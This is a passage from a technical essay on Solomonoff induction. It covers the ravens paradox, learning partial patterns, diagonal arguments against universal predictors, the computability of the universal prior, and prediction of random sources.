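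They were unable to extend the results to random data. If each observation is drawn independently from the three kinds of object the law permits, all the competing terms shrink at the same rate, and whether belief rises or falls depends on the machine and on the draws. Random draws are a better model of bird-watching than a fixed computable sequence, so the theorems don't establish how often seeing a black raven would lower an ornithologist's belief in the law.

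### Whether the criterion is at fault

Leike and Hutter conclude that Nicod's criterion is false as a general principle, and that the learner is right to violate it. They rely on an example by the statistician I. J. Good. One world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in draws a bird at random and gets a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the world with the white raven. If the two worlds were equally probable beforehand, the probability that all ravens are black falls from 50% to about 9%.

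Good's example shows that the criterion has exceptions, which the criterion's defenders can accept. In *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?*, Karmon (2026) treats confirmation by instances as a plausible assumption but notes that it can fail given certain background knowledge, as Good showed.

Good's example justifies only some of the falls in the learner's belief. In his case, the black raven is real evidence for a world with more ravens, one of them white. On an unbroken run of black ravens, the unnormalised learner's belief keeps falling because the learner had counted the possible end of the sequence in favour of the law, and then the sequence continued. That looks like a defect of the semimeasure, and normalising repairs it. The falls on the machine with the apples and after a surprising raven do resemble Good's case, and there Leike and Hutter have the stronger argument.

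They also claim that violating the criterion lets the learner escape a paradox that the philosopher Carl Hempel published in 1945. The paradox depends on Nicod's criterion. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". Under the criterion, a green apple confirms the claim about non-black things, so it should also confirm that all ravens are black.

A few exceptions to the criterion may not be enough to resolve the paradox. *A Conciliatory Answer to the Paradox of the Ravens* defines the paradox so that the criterion need only be true of some terms. Rathmanner and Hutter had already written that the criterion holds in most situations and that the problem remains in those.

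Leike and Hutter's result for the normalised prior brings back the paradoxical conclusion. It applies to every computable sequence that obeys the law, including a sequence of nothing but green apples. After some point in that sequence, every further apple raises the learner's belief that all ravens are black, and the belief tends to one without the learner ever seeing a raven.

Many Bayesians would accept that an apple confirms the law that all ravens are black, provided it does so far less than a black raven. Rathmanner and Hutter hoped that Solomonoff's learner would behave this way, but said that nobody had proved it. Karmon argues that this would not be enough, because people see so many more apples than ravens that the small amounts of support add up. Suppose someone thinks that, if the law is false, half of all ravens are black. By Karmon's measure, all the non-black non-ravens this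 person can expect to see for each black raven together provide about 72% as much support as the raven. He concludes that an apple should count for nothing, and that Bayesian reasoning alone cannot explain why.

Solomonoff's learner does not meet that demand. An advocate can reply that the law, as Leike and Hutter define it, is only a forecast that no non-black raven will appear in this sequence, and a learner that has observed only apples has good reason to expect more apples. The reply is sound, but it means that when the learner's belief in a universal law tends to one, it becomes certain only about the ravens it will observe, while a law about all ravens also covers those it will never observe.

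## A pattern that fixes only every second symbol

In most of the examples so far, one short program determined every symbol that Solomonoff's learner saw. But many regularities determine only part of what a learner observes. In the sequence 00 11 00 00 11, for example, each bit in an odd position is arbitrary and the next bit copies it. After a few pairs, a person stops trying to guess the odd bits and confidently predicts the copies.

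Hutter (2009) writes in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that "every child will quickly realize" what the rule is, but he did not know whether Solomonoff's learner would.

### Why the usual bound does not help

The limit on total error is about 0.69 for each bit of the program that produces the sequence. If no program produces the odd bits, no program produces the whole sequence, and this limit doesn't apply. The instruction "copy the last bit" is very short, but it doesn't produce the sequence by itself.

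Solomonoff's convergence theorem covers sequences whose odd bits come from coin flips, because "flip a fair coin and write the result twice" is a computable source. Hutter asked about sequences whose odd bits come from no computable source, random or deterministic.

Dominance holds on every sequence, but it limits only the learner's total loss, not its loss on the second symbol of each pair. One of the learner's hypotheses is that each pair is a fair coin flip written twice. This hypothesis loses one bit on the first symbol of each pair and nothing on the copy, so after n pairs the learner has lost at most n bits plus a constant. Suppose the learner finds enough structure in the first symbols to lose only 0.9 bits on each. After 1,000 pairs it has lost 100 fewer bits on them than the coin hypothesis, and dominance would still hold if it lost those 100 bits on the copies.

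The same problem arises in *online classification*, where a learner receives an input, predicts its label, and then finds out the correct label. Alternating inputs and labels form a single sequence in which only the label predictions matter. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives the example of images of characters, each followed by the character's code. A fairly simple rule probably maps each image to its character, but the images themselves may have no simple, or even computable, source.

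### Convergence on the copied bits

Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised learner, whose predictions for 0 and 1 add up to one, does learn to predict the copies. Their theorem covers any rule that a program can apply to the bits so far, provided the program always finishes by either predicting the next bit or abstaining. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all are correct, the learner's probability for those bits tends to one, whatever the other bits are.

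The proof compares two ways for a program to print a string. Let x be the sequence up to a point where a copy is due. The learner's error is at most the probability of x followed by the wrong bit, divided by the probability of x followed by the right bit. Normally, a string gets much of its probability from programs that print it and then go on in various ways. But a string that ends with the first violation of the rule marks its own end. We can therefore modify any program to stop as soon as its output breaks the rule, which is possible because checking the rule always finishes. The probability of x followed by the wrong bit is then at most 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. This is roughly the chance that random input makes the machine print exactly x and stop. So the error is at most a constant times

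2^(−K(x)) / M(x followed by the right bit).

The error tends to zero because, as x grows along any infinite sequence, programs that stop exactly at x make up a vanishing share of the weight of all programs whose output begins with x. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved this in an unpublished 2010 note, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version. Andreev and Kumok (2014), in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*, report that Miller gave them a copy. They also note that the share does not shrink for strings made of n zeros followed by a 1. This doesn't contradict the result, because an infinite sequence can begin with at most one such string.

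The requirement that the rule always finishes excludes some rules that are never wrong. Suppose a sequence describes one program after another, and follows each description with a 1 if that program halts and a 0 if it doesn't. A rule could run each program and predict a 1 if it halts, but on a program that runs forever, the rule would never finish and so never abstain. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for rules of this kind in general.

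### Programs that stop before the copy

Without normalisation, the learner's probability for the copied bit need not tend to one, because some programs print the string so far and then nothing more. Lattimore and colleagues first construct a string z after which such programs have almost all the weight.

Suppose we run all programs side by side, starting with an empty string z and a threshold such as 2^(−100). Whenever the programs seen to continue z with a particular bit have a total weight above the threshold, we add the opposite bit to z. Each added bit rules out programs with more than 2^(−100) of the weight, so z stops growing after fewer than 2^100 steps. After that, z0 and z1 each have a probability of at most 2^(−100).

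But z itself is far more probable than z0 and z1 together. The procedure is a program that prints z one bit at a time, and the only number it needs is 100, which takes about 12 bits to describe. If we ignore constants, M(z) is at least 2^(−12), while z0 and z1 together have at most 2^(−99). Programs that print another bit after z therefore contribute at most a 2^(−87) share of M(z).

Joining more and more extreme strings of this kind gives an infinite sequence on which the same thing happens infinitely often. Writing each bit of that sequence twice gives a sequence that follows the copying rule. For every program that prints the original sequence up to some bit and stops, a slightly longer program prints the doubled sequence and stops just before the copy of that bit. So infinitely often, programs that print nothing when a copy is due have at least a fixed share of the weight.

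Suppose such programs have 40% of the weight at one of these points, programs that print the right copy have 59.4%, and programs that print the wrong one have 0.6%. The unnormalised learner gives the right copy a probability of 0.594, and the normalised learner gives it 0.99. Normalising multiplies the probabilities of both bits by the same factor, so the two learners would make the same bets and do equally well. But the unnormalised learner's probabilities never converge to the correct value.

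Lattimore and colleagues found this surprising because, as far as they knew, no earlier result about the learner's predictions depended on normalisation. Bauwens and Kuznetsov expect the failure to occur for some versions of M but not for others.

### How fast the errors shrink

Lattimore and colleagues had no rate of convergence, but they suggested that the total error on the fixed bits might be at most proportional to the complexity of the rule, much as it is for a wholly computable sequence. In 2026, Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that it is not. For some computable patterns, there are infinitely many strings on which the normalised learner's errors on the fixed bits add up to at least a constant times

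log N / (log log N)²,

where N is the length of the string. This has no upper limit as N grows. The pattern in their proof is even simpler than copying, since every second bit is just a 0. They note that the proof also works for repeated bits.

The growth is extremely slow. Without the constant and with base-2 logarithms, the expression is about 1 for a million bits and about 10 for 2^1024 bits. The true worst case may grow faster, but not by much. For any one pattern, Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove an upper limit of a constant times (log N)² (log log N)².

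They also prove that the sum of the *squared* errors on the fixed bits is finite for every sequence that obeys a computable pattern. These two results are compatible because squaring makes small errors much smaller. For example, the errors of Laplace's rule on a run of ones add up to infinity, but their squares add up to only about 0.64. A finite sum of squares still means the errors tend to zero, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove this without the unpublished note. The finite sum also limits the number of wrong bets, because each wrong bet has an error of at least 1/2 and adds at least 1/4 to the sum.

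However, the limit is very high. If the program for the pattern is k bits long, the sum of squares is at most a constant times k⁴ · 4^k. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a power of k can replace the exponential. Their result guarantees that the learner eventually predicts the copies well, but not that it learns the rule as quickly as a child does.

### A game of weights and flows

Both results come from a game that Andreev and Kumok devised. Alice and Bob play on an infinite binary tree, in which each string branches into its two extensions. Alice puts weights on strings, up to a total of one. Bob sends one unit of flow down from the root, and the flow out of a string can't exceed the flow into it. Both may increase their numbers at any time but never reduce them. Alice tries to find a branch along which the ratios of her weight to Bob's flow at each string add up to more than some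 target.

Alice's weight on x represents the probability that a program prints x and then breaks the rule, and Bob's flow through x represents the probability of x. The error is therefore Alice's weight divided by Bob's flow.

If Alice had to place all her weights at the start, Bob could split his flow at each string in proportion to the weight below each branch, and the sum would never exceed one. Alice does better by holding some weight back, as Andreev and Kumok show with a small example in which she first puts 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on 00.

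- If Bob sends less than half of the flow to 0, both ratios exceed 1/2, so their sum exceeds one.
- If he sends more than half to 0, less than half is left for 1. Alice puts her remaining 1/2 there, and that ratio alone exceeds one.
- If he sends exactly half to 0, he must pass all of it on to 00 to keep the sum from exceeding one. Alice then puts her remaining 1/2 on 01. Bob can send at most 1/2 there, so the ratio at 01 is at least one, and the ratio at 0 adds at least another 1/4.

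Alice can reach any target by nesting this trick repeatedly, but the length of the strings she needs grows exponentially with the target, so the lower bound on the learner's total error grows only like a logarithm of N. The division by (log log N)² accounts for the bits needed to describe N.

Bob does better when the ratios are squared. For each i, he prevents any branch from having as many as i(i+1) · 2^i strings with ratios above 2^(−i). When that many appear, he sends just enough extra flow through all of them to bring one ratio down to 2^(−i). Each unit of extra flow uses up i(i+1) units of Alice's weight, so he needs at most 1/(i(i+1)) of his flow for each i, and these limits add up to one. Ratios between 2^(−i) and twice that size can then add up to about 2i(i+1), which grows with i, but their squares add up to at most about 4i(i+1)/2^i, which has a finite sum over all i.

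For the learner, Alice's weights come from M. Bob's flow is then one of the hypotheses in M's mixture, and its program is only slightly longer than the k bits of the rule. By dominance, M gives each string at least about 2^(−k) times Bob's flow. The learner's errors can therefore be about 2^k times as large as Bob's ratios, and squaring gives the factor 4^k.

### Simple labels for complicated inputs

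Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a much better bound for labelling rules. If a k-bit program computes the label within a fixed time limit, which may depend on input length, the sum of squared errors on the labels is at most k³ (log k)⁴ times a constant that depends on the time limit.

| Length of the rule's program | Any computable pattern, k⁴ · 4^k | Labels within a time limit, k³ (log₂ k)⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- |
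| 10 bits | 10 billion | 120,000 |
| 20 bits | 1.8 × 10^17 | 2.8 million |
| 40 bits | 3 × 10^30 | 51 million |

These figures leave out the unknown constants, so they show only how the two limits grow.

The improvement comes from handling all labelling rules of a given length together. These rules may give different labels, but the labels are always in the same positions. Bob can therefore group the rules that give the majority label at each input. Any rule that gives a different label moves to a group at most half the size, so 2^k rules need only about k groups. The time limit makes it possible to list the rules, because a default label can replace the output of any program that takes too long.

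The new bound doesn't depend on the inputs. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films using the video files. The rule should be relatively easy to learn, but any realistic probability distribution over films would be very complex, and it isn't clear what "realistic" means. Solomonoff's original bound for random sources includes the complexity of that distribution, whereas the new one includes only the complexity of the rule.

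Plain errors can still add up to infinity, even if the correct label is always 0, because some input sequences lead the learner to make enough small errors on the labels.

### Leaving the inputs out of the prior

M's hypotheses must predict the inputs as well as the labels. Suppose two hypotheses have fitted all the labels so far. One has the right labelling rule but treats the inputs as fair coin flips. The other predicts the next 20 bits of input exactly but gets the label that follows them wrong. Before that label appears, those 20 bits multiply the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by about a million.

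*Online algorithmic probability* avoids this problem by assigning probabilities only to the labels. It comes from *On-Line Probability, Complexity and Randomness* (Chernov, Shen and colleagues, 2008), which studies processes in which only some events have probabilities. Each hypothesis receives the inputs and predicts the label that follows each one. A new input doesn't change the hypotheses' weights, so only labels count as evidence.

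The proof for the repeating block then applies to the labels alone. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that if a k-bit program always gives the correct label, the total error is at most k ln 2 plus a constant. This holds for any sequence of inputs, even without normalisation. For a 20-bit rule, this bound is about 14 plus the constant.

But somebody has to tell the learner which symbols are inputs and which are labels. The normalised version of M doesn't need to be told, and it eventually learns a computable pattern wherever the fixed bits occur in the sequence. Labelling problems can be written as one long sequence, as Solomonoff claimed of almost all induction problems, but writing them that way loses the constant bound on total error.

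*Subsequence Induction (draft)* describes a predictor for a related setting in which each competing program chooses which bits to predict. If a program is fast enough, the predictor gives the correct answers on that program's chosen bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability the program gives them. This is dominance applied to part of a sequence, so good predictions elsewhere can't make up for bad ones on those bits.

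## A sequence computed from the learner's own predictions

A program can generate a sequence by running a copy of the learner and always printing the bit to which the copy assigns the lower probability. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this idea against Rudolf Carnap, who was developing an inductive logic to measure how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam treated Carnap's project as an attempt to design a "universal learning machine" and argued that no such machine is possible.

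Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* reports that Putnam thought a universal learning machine had to meet two conditions. It must eventually detect every computable pattern, so that the probability it assigns to the pattern's next symbol rises above 1/2 and stays there. Its predictions must also be computable.

### Always the less likely bit

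Take any computable predictor and repeat three steps.

1. Run the predictor on the bits printed so far.
2. Print the bit to which it gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two are equal.
3. Add that bit to the sequence and return to the first step.

The predictor always finishes its calculation, so these steps form a program, and the sequence that program prints is computable. But the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2. Its log loss is therefore at least one bit per symbol, which is no better than a coin-flip guess, however long the sequence runs.

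| Predictor | Sequence that the procedure prints |
| --- | --- |
| Always gives each bit 1/2 | 0000000... |
| Mixture of "repeat 01" and a fair coin | 1000000... |
| Laplace's rule | 0101010... |
| One copy of Laplace's rule for bits after a 0, another for bits after a 1 | 001, then 0011 repeated forever |

The second predictor gives a slightly higher probability to 0 at the start, so the procedure prints a 1. That rules out "repeat 01" and leaves only the coin, so every later step is a tie. The fourth predictor learns 010101... easily, but the procedure applied to its own predictions produces a different sequence that it fails to learn.

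All four sequences are simple, and one could add any of them to the predictor's hypotheses. But this creates a new predictor, and the procedure prints a different sequence for it.

Some computable predictors give their probabilities only as estimates, whose margin of error can be made arbitrarily small. The procedure may then be unable to tell whether a probability is exactly 1/2. It can still shrink the margin at each step and print the bit with the lower estimate. The predictor's probability for that bit may slightly exceed 1/2, but the procedure can keep the total saving below one bit over the whole sequence.

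A mixture that gave this sequence a positive weight w would have a total loss of at most −log₂ w bits. The predictor's loss has no limit, so the predictor must give the sequence a probability of zero. Every computable predictor therefore rules out at least one computable sequence from the start, so none can learn them all. Mathematicians call this kind of proof a *diagonal argument*.

### Carnap's reply and Putnam's alternative

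Carnap replied that he only wanted to learn laws of "finite span", in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam thought a learner should be able to discover, for example, that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Putnam held that scientists could discover it, so a faithful account of their methods had to allow for it.

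Carnap's narrower aim is achievable, at least for laws that fix every symbol. Any such law produces a sequence that eventually repeats, and a program can list all such sequences, so a computable mixture can learn every one of them. The procedure generates a sequence that this mixture fails to learn, but that sequence never settles into repetition. The failure matters if one wants a learner for all computable patterns, as Solomonoff did, but not if one only wants a learner for the laws that physicists consider.

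Putnam claimed that another method could meet both conditions. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and the method accepts the earliest proposal that fits all the data. If the true hypothesis is computable and somebody proposes it, the method eventually accepts it and never gives it up.

The weakness is in the phrase "somebody proposes it". Sterkenburg draws on a 1994 analysis by the philosophers Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, who treat the stream of proposals as outside help. No program can list every computable sequence and nothing else, so the stream either omits some of them or is incomputable. If Putnam's method may use an incomputable stream, a Bayesian learner may too, by adding the proposals to its mixture. The diagonal argument therefore applies to every method of prediction and gives no special reason to reject those that use probabilities.

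### Calculations that may never finish

The mixture of all computable probability distributions meets Putnam's first condition, so it cannot meet the second. Levin's larger class of semi-computable semimeasures avoids part of the problem because some of its calculations never finish.

A similar argument about functions shows how. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on that give an answer for every number. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and give an answer for every number. But g differs from each fₙ at n, so it isn't on the list. No such list is therefore possible. The contradiction disappears if the list may also include programs that run forever on some inputs. When fₙ(n) never finishes, neither does g(n), so g can be on the list.

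In the same way, M can belong to the class of semimeasures it mixes. The procedure does not work against M because it must determine which of M(x0) and M(x1) is smaller. Running more programs gives rising estimates of both. The estimates may be 0.003 and 0.002 at some point, but a program found later may reverse their order, so the procedure can never safely print a bit.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this procedure to prove that no program can compute M. If one could, the procedure would print a computable sequence, perhaps with a program of 1,000 bits. Dominance would then keep the probability that M gives to any beginning of the sequence at or above 2^(−1,000), ignoring the constant. But each new symbol at least halves this probability, so after 1,001 symbols it would be at most 2^(−1,001), a contradiction.

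The sequence that always takes the bit less likely under M still exists mathematically, and M loses at least one bit per symbol on it. But no program prints this sequence, so M's guarantee for computable sequences does not cover it.

### Predictions that a program can only approach

M assigns probabilities to whole strings, and a program can approximate these from below. A learner needs the probability that the next bit is 1, which is M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of M(x1) and M(x) only rise as the program runs, but their ratio can rise or fall. For example, if the estimates of M(x) and M(x1) are 0.004 and 0.003, the prediction for a 1 is 0.75. If the search then finds more programs that print x followed by a 0, the estimate of M(x) might rise to 0.010, and the prediction would fall to 0.3.

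Sterkenburg shows, with a modified diagonal argument that uses runs of ones, that there is no way to approach the predictions from below.

Suppose a program could produce rising lower bounds for the learner's predictions. A second program could then use them to build a sequence, starting with a run of ones. It calculates the bounds on the probability of another 1 after runs of every length, until one bound exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because the endless run of ones is computable and the learner learns it. The second program ends the run at that length and writes a 0. It then does the same with the ones after the 0. The sequence that continues with ones forever is again computable, so some bound again exceeds 1/2, and another 0 follows. Repeating this gives runs of ones separated by single zeros.

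The resulting sequence would be computable, but the learner would give each of its infinitely many zeros a probability below 1/2. That contradicts the theorem that the learner's predictions converge on every computable sequence, so no program can produce such bounds. The original procedure had to compare two probabilities, but this one only has to confirm that one of them exceeds 1/2, which a rising lower bound can do.

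Leike and Hutter had proved the same result using sequences in which every second bit copies the one before. If M's predictions could be approached from below, we could define a hypothesis that agrees with M about the free bits and is certain about the copies. By dominance, the ratio of M's probability to this hypothesis's probability would be at least some fixed positive constant for every string that obeys the copying rule. That ratio is the product of M's predictions for the copied bits. But on one such sequence, programs that stop printing make those predictions fall infinitely often below some fixed value less than one, so the product tends to zero, which is again a contradiction.

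M's predictions are still *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value. One can stop the program at any time and use its latest estimate, but cannot tell how far off that estimate is.

| Version of the learner | Probability of a string | Prediction of the next bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M | Approachable from below | Approachable only in the limit |
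| M, normalised | Approachable only in the limit | Approachable only in the limit |
| M without the programs that stop printing | Not approachable even in the limit | Not approachable even in the limit |

Leike and Hutter prove the last row only for particular universal machines. Removing the programs that eventually stop printing would make M's predictions easier to interpret, but this would first require determining which programs print forever. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal model should at least be limit computable, because otherwise an ordinary computer cannot approximate it.

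Counting every limit-computable predictor as a possible method and looking for the best one doesn't rescue universality. Sterkenburg points out that the original diagonal argument then works again, using a device that can tell which programs halt. Still more powerful devices don't help, because one of the two diagonal arguments applies at every level of this hierarchy.

### Powerful predictors need long programs

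No computable predictor learns every computable sequence. Legg proves in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short program can learn all the reasonably simple ones either, even with unlimited time, memory and data. He considers predictors that name the next bit outright, and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

Short predictors can learn some very complex sequences. The rule "always predict 0" learns any sequence that is eventually all zeros, even if a million patternless bits come first. But a predictor that learns *every* sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate must be at least about n bits long.

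The proof uses a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts. A program for this sequence can consist of the predictor and a short fixed instruction to reverse each prediction, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. The predictor gets every bit wrong, so it never learns the sequence. If it learns every sequence that has a program of up to n bits, then any program for this sequence must be longer than n bits. The predictor must therefore be longer than n bits minus the length of the fixed instruction.

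Predictors of almost this length exist. Legg's construction runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and predicts according to one that matches the data. It can't wait indefinitely for slow programs, because some will never print another symbol. Legg therefore builds in the number of programs that print forever, so the predictor can answer once that many have printed enough symbols. For n = 1,000, storing this number takes about 1,021 bits.

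That is about as much text as this sentence contains, but no general method can calculate the number. Legg also proves that, for any consistent and sufficiently rich system of axioms, once n is large enough, no proof in the system can show that any particular predictor learns all sequences of up to n bits. If there were such a proof, a short program could search through all proofs, find one and print the predictor. The program would need little more than the value of n, so it would describe the predictor in far fewer than n bits, which is impossible for large n. Legg estimates that for reasonable axioms and machines, the limit is around n = 1,000.

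These results may exaggerate the practical problem, because the hard sequences are very slow to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate using fewer than 2^n steps for the nth symbol, for all but finitely many n. To predict the next symbol after n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and uses the first one that fits. It can learn almost any sequence anyone could generate, but after 100 bits it may need about 6 × 10^60 steps to make one prediction.

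Some computable sequence defeats this predictor too, but computing it takes longer than the time limit for the fast sequences, because the program has to run the predictor at every step. An ordinary source would not normally do this, so the diagonal argument matters in practice mainly when an opponent has a copy of the predictor and enough computing power to run it. The theoretical limit holds even without an opponent, because a universal learner is supposed to handle every computable sequence, including this one.

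### Stopping in time to answer

Anyone who uses M's limit-computable predictions must eventually stop calculating and give a number. Sterkenburg considers how they might decide when to stop. If a program can follow their stopping rule, the rule and the calculation together form a computable predictor, so it fails on some computable sequence. If no program can follow the rule, nobody can obtain M's predictions in practice, even though a program can approach them.

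A natural answer to the objection that nobody can compute M is to approximate it, usually by limiting the search. For example, one can run programs for a fixed time and give more weight to strings produced by short programs. As the time limit grows, the results approach those of the ideal learner. Another objection is that M depends on the choice of universal machine. The standard answer is that all Solomonoff priors eventually agree.

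Neth argues that an advocate cannot use both answers for the same learner. The ideal priors agree in the long run because they give probability zero to the same events, but they are not computable. A computable approximation must give probability zero to the sequence computed from its own predictions. Another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability, and then the theorem that guarantees agreement doesn't apply.

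Two predictors from the table show how the same data can move learners from near agreement on a question to complete disagreement, although neither is a serious approximation of M. Laplace's rule gives "0101... forever" a probability of zero, and the mixture of "repeat 01" and a fair coin initially gives it 1/33. If the sequence keeps alternating, the mixture's probability approaches one while that of Laplace's rule stays at zero. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalises this. If one learner gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two of them moving towards maximal disagreement.

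If we accepted only approximations that give probability zero to the same events, they would agree in the long run, but they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance. Ruling those sequences out assumes more about the world than that it is computable, and the theory was meant to avoid any further assumption.

Neth also considers an advocate who says that the approximation is just a tool for reporting predictions, while their real probabilities are those of M. This escapes the dilemma if a person or machine can have an incomputable prior. Neth doubts that they can, because it seems plausible that anything physical can represent and act on only computable priors. The advocate would also have to explain what connects the reported numbers to M at any given time, since nobody can tell how far apart they are.

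The dilemma is about guarantees and doesn't show that sensible approximations usually disagree. Two computable mixtures that both include a pattern will both learn it if it continues. But if their designers started from different machines or cut off the search differently, one mixture may include a pattern that the other never learns.

### Whether M can be a gold standard

In 1997, Solomonoff wrote that algorithmic probability could serve as a "gold standard" for induction systems even though it is incomputable. Philosophers sometimes defend ideals of rationality in the same way. No human can be perfectly consistent, but people may still be able to use the ideal to judge which changes would be improvements. On this view, a predictor gets better as it searches more programs for longer, because it gets closer to M.

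Sterkenburg accepts that larger limits give a better approximation in a clear sense, but denies that we can learn much about actual methods from this. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on its calculations so that the predictor counts as an approximation of M. For example, a machine could imitate Laplace's rule when the first input bit is 0 and, when it is 1, wait a million steps before running the rest of the input on an ordinary universal machine. This machine is still universal, because waiting doesn't change the output. But an approximation that stops every program before its millionth step can predict only with Laplace's rule.

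An advocate can reply that we chose the machine to suit the predictor. If we fix an ordinary machine first and then raise the limits, the predictor can learn more patterns, and it can learn any given computable sequence once the limits reach some finite size. This is an improvement that Laplace's rule doesn't make, however long it runs.

The reply depends on what counts as an ordinary machine, but all universal machines are equally justified under the theory. Designers also need to know which of two approximations is better with the resources they have, but the theory provides no way to tell. M became the standard because it learns all computable sequences, which no computable approximation can do. Sterkenburg concludes that advice to approximate M amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks designers would do better to examine the assumptions their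 methods inevitably rely on.

He also asks why M should be the standard. If the standard need not be computable, the simpler mixture over all computable probability distributions will do. Its predictions add up to one, and it assumes only that some computable distribution generates the data. Levin's semimeasures were meant to give a universal predictor that was still nearly computable. An advocate of M can answer that its predictions are at least limit computable, which gives a programmer a starting point. But this again defends M by how close it is to being computable, and the stopping problem remains.

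### Predicting with limited time

In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of random programs, in an attempt to do the search for programs in advance. Minimising average log loss on such data pushes a network's predictions towards those of the mixture that generated the data. Once trained, the network can predict quickly because it doesn't have to search. Larger networks generally did better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence. The results suggest that such data can teach a network a wide range of patterns. But a trained network is still a computable predictor, so its own predictions can be used to compute a sequence that it predicts badly.

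More recent work studies what a program can compute *efficiently*, rather than what it can compute at all. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys this research, which uses *time-bounded* Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given number of steps. Unlike K, this is computable, because one can run every program up to the relevant length for the allowed number of steps. But the number of programs doubles with each extra bit, so this direct search soon becomes impractical.

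The survey covers research on when good estimates of time-bounded complexity would be enough for efficient prediction in Solomonoff's manner. An efficient way to estimate this complexity would not automatically make such prediction possible, because a method that detects whether a short, fast program exists need not find the program. However, Goldberg and colleagues report many cases in which researchers have indirectly turned detection methods into learning methods. Time limits also undermine some of the theory behind M. For ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, describing two strings together takes about as many bits as describing the first and then describing the second with the first as input, but this rule can fail when the programs have to be fast.

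They add that predicting or learning in full generality is intractable if standard conjectures in cryptography are true. Suppose a fast program stretches a secret key of 256 random bits into a million bits that no efficient method can tell apart from coin flips. Over the entire output, Solomonoff's learner would lose at most 256 bits plus the length of the program and a constant. An efficient predictor would lose nearly a million bits, because any predictor that did noticeably better than chance could be used to tell the output from coin flips. The program runs quickly and does not need a copy of the predictor, so this limit applies to sequences that are easy to generate. Goldberg and colleagues expect efficient methods to be more likely for narrower classes of source.

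## Coin flips and sources that no program can reproduce

The shortest program that prints a particular terabyte of fair coin flips is almost certainly about a terabyte long. An online discussion, *Solomonoff induction on a random string*, begins with the worry that a learner whose hypotheses are programs would settle on such a program and predict badly with it.

The learner never settles on a single program. One of its simplest programs copies random input to the output. If this program has printed the flips so far, its input must have started with the same bits, and its next input bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The program's remaining weight therefore splits evenly between the two predictions, however many flips the learner has seen.

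### What a false pattern costs

A fair coin sometimes produces a sequence that looks regular, such as 01010101, which has probability 1/256. After seeing it, the toy learner whose only hypotheses are "repeat 01" and a fair coin gives another 0 a probability of 17/18. If the next flip is a 1, the learner loses 4.17 bits on it. However, it lost only 4.87 bits on the first eight flips, while a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability lost 8. After nine flips, the learner has lost 9.04 bits in total and the other predictor 9, so the false pattern has left the learner only 0.04 bits behind.

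Coin flips rarely produce a false pattern that lasts. There are at most 2^k programs of k bits, and each matches n coin flips with probability 2^(−n), so the chance that any of them matches is at most 2^(k−n). To become about a million times as probable as the coin, a program must be about 20 bits shorter than the flips it reproduces, and the chance that any program of that length matches is at most about one in a million.

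The same reasoning works for biased sources. The example in the discussion is a die that gives "Off" on a 1 and "On" on any other number. A good code can compress the results to about 0.65 bits per roll, so the short programs that still fit the data mostly consist of a decoder and the compressed results. Given more random input, such a decoder prints "On" about five times in six, so the probability the learner gives to "On" approaches 5/6.

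One participant objected that a machine could skew the predictions forever by letting shorter code print zeros. The proposed machine used programs that print a finite string and halt, with extra instructions that add zeros at the end. The participant later conceded that this design probably broke a condition of the convergence theorem.

### How fast the learner finds the odds

For random sources, Solomonoff's theorem limits the squared differences between the learner's probabilities and the true ones. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, give it in this form: if the source has prior weight w, the expected sum of the squared differences over the whole sequence is at most

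½ ln(1/w).

With w = 2^(−K), this is about 0.35 for each bit of the shortest program for the source.

The proof again starts with dominance. On every string, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the true source's by at most ln(1/w). At each step, the expected excess is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. For example, if the true probability is 0.5 and the mixture's is 0.6, the expected excess is 0.0204, and twice the squared difference is 0.02. Adding up the steps and dividing by two gives the bound.

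If a 20-bit program describes the die, the limit is 6.9, so the learner's probability misses the true one by more than 0.1 at most 693 times on average. Hutter and Muchnik also show that a much larger total is very unlikely. They measure differences between the square roots of the probabilities, which gives a limit of ln(1/w), and the total has less than a 1% chance of exceeding that limit by 10 or more.

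Hutter derives a similar result for bets. Over six million rolls, someone who knew the die would always bet on "On" and expect to be wrong a million times. The learner expects to be wrong at most about 1,010,600 times. The bound on these extra wrong bets grows with the length of the sequence, but more slowly than the number of unavoidable ones, so the ratio of the learner's expected wrong bets to the informed bettor's tends to one.

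### A bias that no program can compute

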